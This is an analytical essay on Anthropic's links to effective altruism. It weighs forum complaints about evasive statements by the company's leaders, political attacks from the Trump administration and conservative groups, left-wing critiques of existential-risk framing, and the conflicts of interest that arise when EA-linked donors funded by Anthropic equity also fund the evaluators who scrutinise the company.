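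Nanda acknowledged that this had drawbacks. Mjreard claimed in the thread that nobody cared about EA except its members and a few critics arguing in bad faith. Nanda disagreed, saying that many people in AI and technology had a low opinion of the movement because of Bankman-Fried and the widespread belief that EA was behind Altman's firing. Mjreard conceded some of this but thought evasive comments were a big part of why EA's reputation had become so bad.

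### Does a small evasion predict a large one?

Gloor came to share burner2's worry about higher stakes. He reasoned that leaders who can resist the temptations of great power should find it comparatively easy not to distort the truth about their own past. He lowered his opinion of the integrity of Anthropic's leaders, but he thought some critics on the forum took too little account of the difficult tradeoffs those leaders faced.

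Jason was surprised that the statements had surprised anyone. Investors had valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion, and he thought nearly all executives of companies that size use evasive corporate language. If both honest and dishonest executives use it, it is weak evidence of whether a particular executive is honest. He suspected that people on the forum had been treating a commitment to EA like a measles vaccine, as protection against corruption so reliable that they could stop thinking about the risk. He thought they should treat it more like a flu shot until there was better evidence, particularly since several effective altruists had been involved in the FTX fraud. Gloor said the point gave him pause, but he still thought that some leaders resist corruption much better than others and that choosing the right ones matters.

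Jason's argument limits what anyone can learn from the Wired quotations, but it doesn't refute burner2's conclusion. burner2 wrote that many people trusted Anthropic more than its competitors. Learning that its leaders talk like other executives is a reason for those people to trust Anthropic less than they did, even if it is no reason to trust it less than its competitors.

Anthropic's statements about safety are much better evidence of how honest it is on higher-stakes matters than its statements about EA. Mikhail Samin later collected a long list of complaints about its safety statements. One was that Dario Amodei had led early investors, including Moskovitz, to believe that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it then did. One admirer of Samin's article wrote that effective altruists had trusted OpenAI and then Anthropic and had been "fooled twice". A more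 sceptical reader thought Samin had not done enough to distinguish deception from a change of mind.

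## Why did critics on the left and right object to the ties?

Most of the forum's critics belonged to the movement and were annoyed that Anthropic's leaders seemed embarrassed by it. They didn't object to the ties themselves. Outside effective altruism, the more common complaint is that the ties do harm by giving a few rich donors too much say over AI. The two complaints need different evidence. If Anthropic had listed its links to effective altruism on its home page, nobody could accuse it of hiding them, but anyone who thinks the movement is a bad influence would be just as worried.

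### Sacks and the billion dollars

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay warning that AI companies were "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Regulatory capture happens when a company or interest group shapes regulation for its own benefit. Sacks was suggesting that Anthropic frightens lawmakers into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

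Neither remark mentions effective altruism, but Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made that connection the same week. He argued that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Dario Amodei responded on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic gained an advantage over its large competitors, since Anthropic already published such protocols and had less to change.

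Amodei's statement never mentions effective altruism. The omission is weak evidence of evasion, because Sacks hadn't raised the subject. But Krishnan had, and the statement was detailed enough to include a think tank's measurements of political bias in chatbots.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said it was one of several companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, trying to deploy AI safely. He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, which gave him a financial interest in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, but this did not address whether Hoffman was right about Anthropic.

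In November, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Weiss-Blatt's finding that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

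Weiss-Blatt had earlier put the figure at half a billion dollars since 2014, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She later explained in a post on X that two tallies, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gave her totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Nearly all of that $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021, and a nonprofit can hold such a gift for years before spending it. So "over $1 billion" is a reasonable estimate of what the field has received, but it overstates what the field has spent. Much of the spending went on technical research that few people have heard of.

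The figure also doesn't support the argument Sacks based on it. He noted that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the same polling found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where these donors have spent far less. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. One would expect the public to share the donors' fears if the donors' money had caused them.

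Open Philanthropy's spokesperson didn't dispute the sum. The spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", that leaders in both parties shared this view, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. This is a fair defence of the spending, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the movement against AI risk is "top down", with hundreds of groups depending on a handful of donors.

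Sacks's two accusations are also hard to reconcile. In October he treated Anthropic's warnings as a commercial trick, and in November he blamed a network of true believers. A company can profit from a fear its leaders sincerely hold, but then "fear-mongering" is the wrong word. The journalist Reed Albergotti, who has spent years judging corporate claims, thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he saw the dispute as a real disagreement about what the technology will become.

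### The campaign of 2026

By April 2026 Sacks had left his White House job and started a political fundraising group focused on AI, but suspicion of Anthropic continued. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a complaint that money from the safety movement was being used to promote regulation that would favour Anthropic. The company has said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

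*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a network of EA "megadonors" and people connected to Anthropic who have spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The group counts more than $611 million in political donations and says 99.8% went to Democrats. It argues that the money does harm by funding opposition to Trump's AI policies.

Nobody has spent $37.8 billion of the $43 billion, more than 85% of the total. That amount matches an estimate of what the co-founders' 80% pledge might be worth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from June 2026, calls the estimate "a projection based on reported ownership stakes" and notes that the pledge names no recipients. The Bull Moose Project nevertheless expects "politically aligned" giving. The group's figure is now much too low as an estimate of the founders' promised giving,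 because the pledge was worth $112 billion at Anthropic's offering price. The figure was also never evidence of how the money would be used.

The political total has a different flaw. Moskovitz's $135 million is only 22% of it. The report also counts Hoffman and Reed Hastings, one of Anthropic's directors, as part of the same class of funders, although neither is known as an effective altruist. A list of rich Democrats with some connection to Anthropic will naturally show donations mostly to Democrats. The list also includes Bankman-Fried, who said after FTX collapsed that he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats through groups that don't name their donors. The 99.8% Democratic share can't include that money.

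The claims about Washington are better supported. Coefficient Giving has paid for fellowships that place people who work on AI policy in Senate offices and federal agencies, and these fellows may well influence their employers' views on AI.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them with employee-like access. The New York Post responded by attacking METR in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026). The article called METR's people "globalists who believe in open borders" and said that effective altruists think technology can solve all the world's problems. That is nearly the opposite of what effective altruists who work on AI believe, since they fear that AI may kill everybody. Further down, the article defines effective altruism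 better, as using reason and tech fortunes to do the most good.

The Post was right that METR has roots in EA. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded, and several of its prominent employees used to work for Open Philanthropy. Barrabi objects to concealment here, saying that METR only purports to be independent. Two days later, the Washington Examiner made a similar complaint about other organisations in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

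A week later, Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser from outside the White House. The adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and calls the Amodei family's connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentions abortion and veganism, without tying either directly to Dario Amodei.

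The memo's list is partly right. Many effective altruists think a foreigner's life matters as much as a fellow citizen's, and Coefficient Giving has funded work on the welfare of shrimp. But the word "over" is wrong, since effective altruists send money abroad mainly because saving a life there costs less, and one can care about shrimp without preferring them to families. Calling Amodei a builder of the movement is also an exaggeration. He was an early donor and adviser, but other people founded its main organisations.

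The hostility extended beyond Trump's side. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Like Hoffman, this donor had money at stake.

Some effective altruists want to stop Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single EA machine working for the company. In the comments on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, Greg Colbourn argued that the movement should bar Anthropic from its conferences, stop advertising its jobs and protest against it. He objected to its push for ever more capable AI and to Amodei's remarks about racing China. Another commenter, David Manheim, doubted that such a scattered movement could take that position. Outside the forum, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried but thought this made the company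 worse. He argued that by building AI while talking about safety, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

### Attention and present harms

Critics on the left had noticed the funding before the Bull Moose Project did. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) drew attention to Open Philanthropy grants to the RAND Corporation of $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion, and he became an Anthropic trustee in September 2023. This overlap doesn't show that RAND's research favoured Anthropic.

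*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article originally from Politico, reported that some AI and biosecurity researchers also worried that EA's billionaire backers, many with close ties to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, were trying to distract Washington from the harm AI was already doing. One researcher, who stayed anonymous for fear of trouble with funders linked to EA, called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration".

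*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making, explains the reasoning behind this worry. It argues that a focus on human extinction directs attention to imagined catastrophes with "large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. In its view, the focus looks neutral because nobody is in favour of extinction, but it avoids questions that voters disagree about, such as who should bear the costs of a new technology. This is a good criticism of arguments that rest on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, but it is weaker against people who think the chance of catastrophe is high.

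Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, went further and blamed the AI companies. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares them to tobacco firms, which avoided regulation by demanding more evidence of harm. He argues that AI companies avoid it by talking about the end of civilisation instead of discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction in September 2023, praised its voluntary rules moments later and then pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He doesn't mention effective altruism, and he admits that the companies are more likely to have noticed what worked than to have planned it together in secret.

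Sacks and Kayser-Bril agree that frightening talk serves AI companies, but Sacks thinks it brings regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks it keeps regulation away. Anthropic's record in America fits Kayser-Bril's account poorly, because the company supported SB 53 and opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. It does give some support to the narrower complaint about attention, since SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks and does little about biased hiring software. But Adelstein's point applies here too. If most people still worry about cheating, bias and jobs after years of warnings about extinction, the warnings haven't distracted the public very much, though they may have distracted some lawmakers.

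### Fortunes and good intentions

Shultz, who writes for the newsletter Hard Reset, makes both complaints in an essay published the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He accuses the Amodei siblings of concealment, saying they are "full of it". His best new evidence is a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog in which Dario Amodei reasoned much as an effective altruist would about whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis in adults or to one vaccinating African children. Amodei leaned towards tuberculosis at first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, but he later changed his mind.

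But Shultz also quotes Amodei saying on a 2023 podcast that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". That is franker than anything Wired printed from his sister two years later, so "full of it" is too harsh a verdict on him.

Shultz also complains that EA encourages rich technologists to believe they know better than everyone else where their money should go. He finds it "unbecoming" to put a number on a human life for the purposes of charity. Many people share that reaction, but a donor with $10,000 and two good charities has to compare them, and health services make similar comparisons when they decide which drugs to buy. His objection to the donors' power is harder to answer, because when a few unelected people give away more than most governments spend on aid, their opinions matter enormously.

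The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, focuses more on how the money affects the people who have it. She argues that utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, makes it easy to mistake self-interest for the general good. For example, an effective altruist can justify a mansion by saying that it will attract more rich donors. She also repeats a former Anthropic employee's recollection that an interviewer asked him whether he would give two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares.

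Stock says that several of Anthropic's bosses have ties to the movement and that Amodei denies any current affiliation, but she doesn't accuse the company of hiding anything. Her argument about temptation is good, but promising in advance to give away a fixed share of one's wealth is a sensible defence against such temptation, provided that people keep the promise.

d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, begins with the case for the company, including its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He rejects that case. Anthropic's story, he writes, is one of "hubris presenting itself as morality", in which brilliant young people who are certain of their own virtue have acquired colossal power over everyone else. Neither his article nor Stock's belongs to a party's campaign. D'Ancona shares the safety movement's fear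 that AI could kill us all, and he blames Anthropic for bringing that danger closer.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

The most serious objection to the ties came from inside effective altruism. In the 2025 thread, a commenter guessed that Anthropic shares held by people aligned with EA might be worth between $5 billion and $30 billion, or more. Jason replied that this gave the movement a conflict of interest, because its members believed their allies owned a large part of the company and hoped those allies would spend the money on the movement's goals.

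Jason worried that people in EA would go easy on Anthropic, be extra hard on OpenAI or slant their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. This could happen without any threats, because a researcher who hopes for a grant may soften a criticism even if the donor would have welcomed it. Outsiders would then have good reason to discount what EA groups said about AI, and the groups would find it hard to prove that money hadn't influenced them. He also predicted that powerful opponents such as OpenAI would exploit the conflict if people started listening to EA more. Sacks, the Bull Moose Project and the Post soon made that kind of attack.

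Later estimates are larger than that guess. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, reports an estimate of $156 billion, assuming a share price of about $95. This includes $80 billion in company stock for a new Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion that Anthropic has promised in matching donations. It excludes the founders' $112 billion. D'Ancona's total is $390 billion, but he used the opening price of $111.50 and assumed that staff would give half of their equity. The shares closed at $97.17 that day and fell 13% the next day, which would cut his total by about a quarter.

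Much of this money will probably go to causes like global health and animal welfare, which have no role in overseeing Anthropic. But AI safety is a small field. One per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about the same as the lower of Weiss-Blatt's totals for all the funding the field had received.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a possible loop in which effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they give money to the organisations that evaluate those companies. A donor who works at Anthropic will prefer groups that want AI companies to be careful over groups that want Anthropic to close. If thousands of employees make the same reasonable choice, the harshest critics will have the least money.

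Small groups already depend on a few donors. Redwood Research, which tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. In November 2025 it then received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood would find it very hard to ignore a funder of that size.

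Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that its potential donors at Anthropic are just a collection of individuals. Smith still calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger also says that research groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, because governments have had trouble keeping skilled staff and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a strong practical point, since an evaluator with an awkward donor is better than no evaluator, as long as people know about the donor.

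METR is a harder case because Amodei compared embedding it in an AI company to placing supervisors inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is absurd because a bank supervisor works for the government, while METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic can make them leave. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everybody expected the money to end up at METR but concedes that this is unproven. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges's argument about authority does not depend on METR having ties to effective altruism.

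There is some evidence against outright capture of evaluators. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is the main funder of SaferAI, which grades AI companies on risk management. SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, although it still ranks the company first. METR has sought donors outside the usual circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. So an evaluator with ties to Anthropic can still criticise it, but these cases predate most of the new money.

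Jason suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the people who decide on grants. Disclosure would also help, because readers can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about. The complaint about concealment therefore matters even to people who don't care what the Amodeis call themselves. There is still time to make such arrangements. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.
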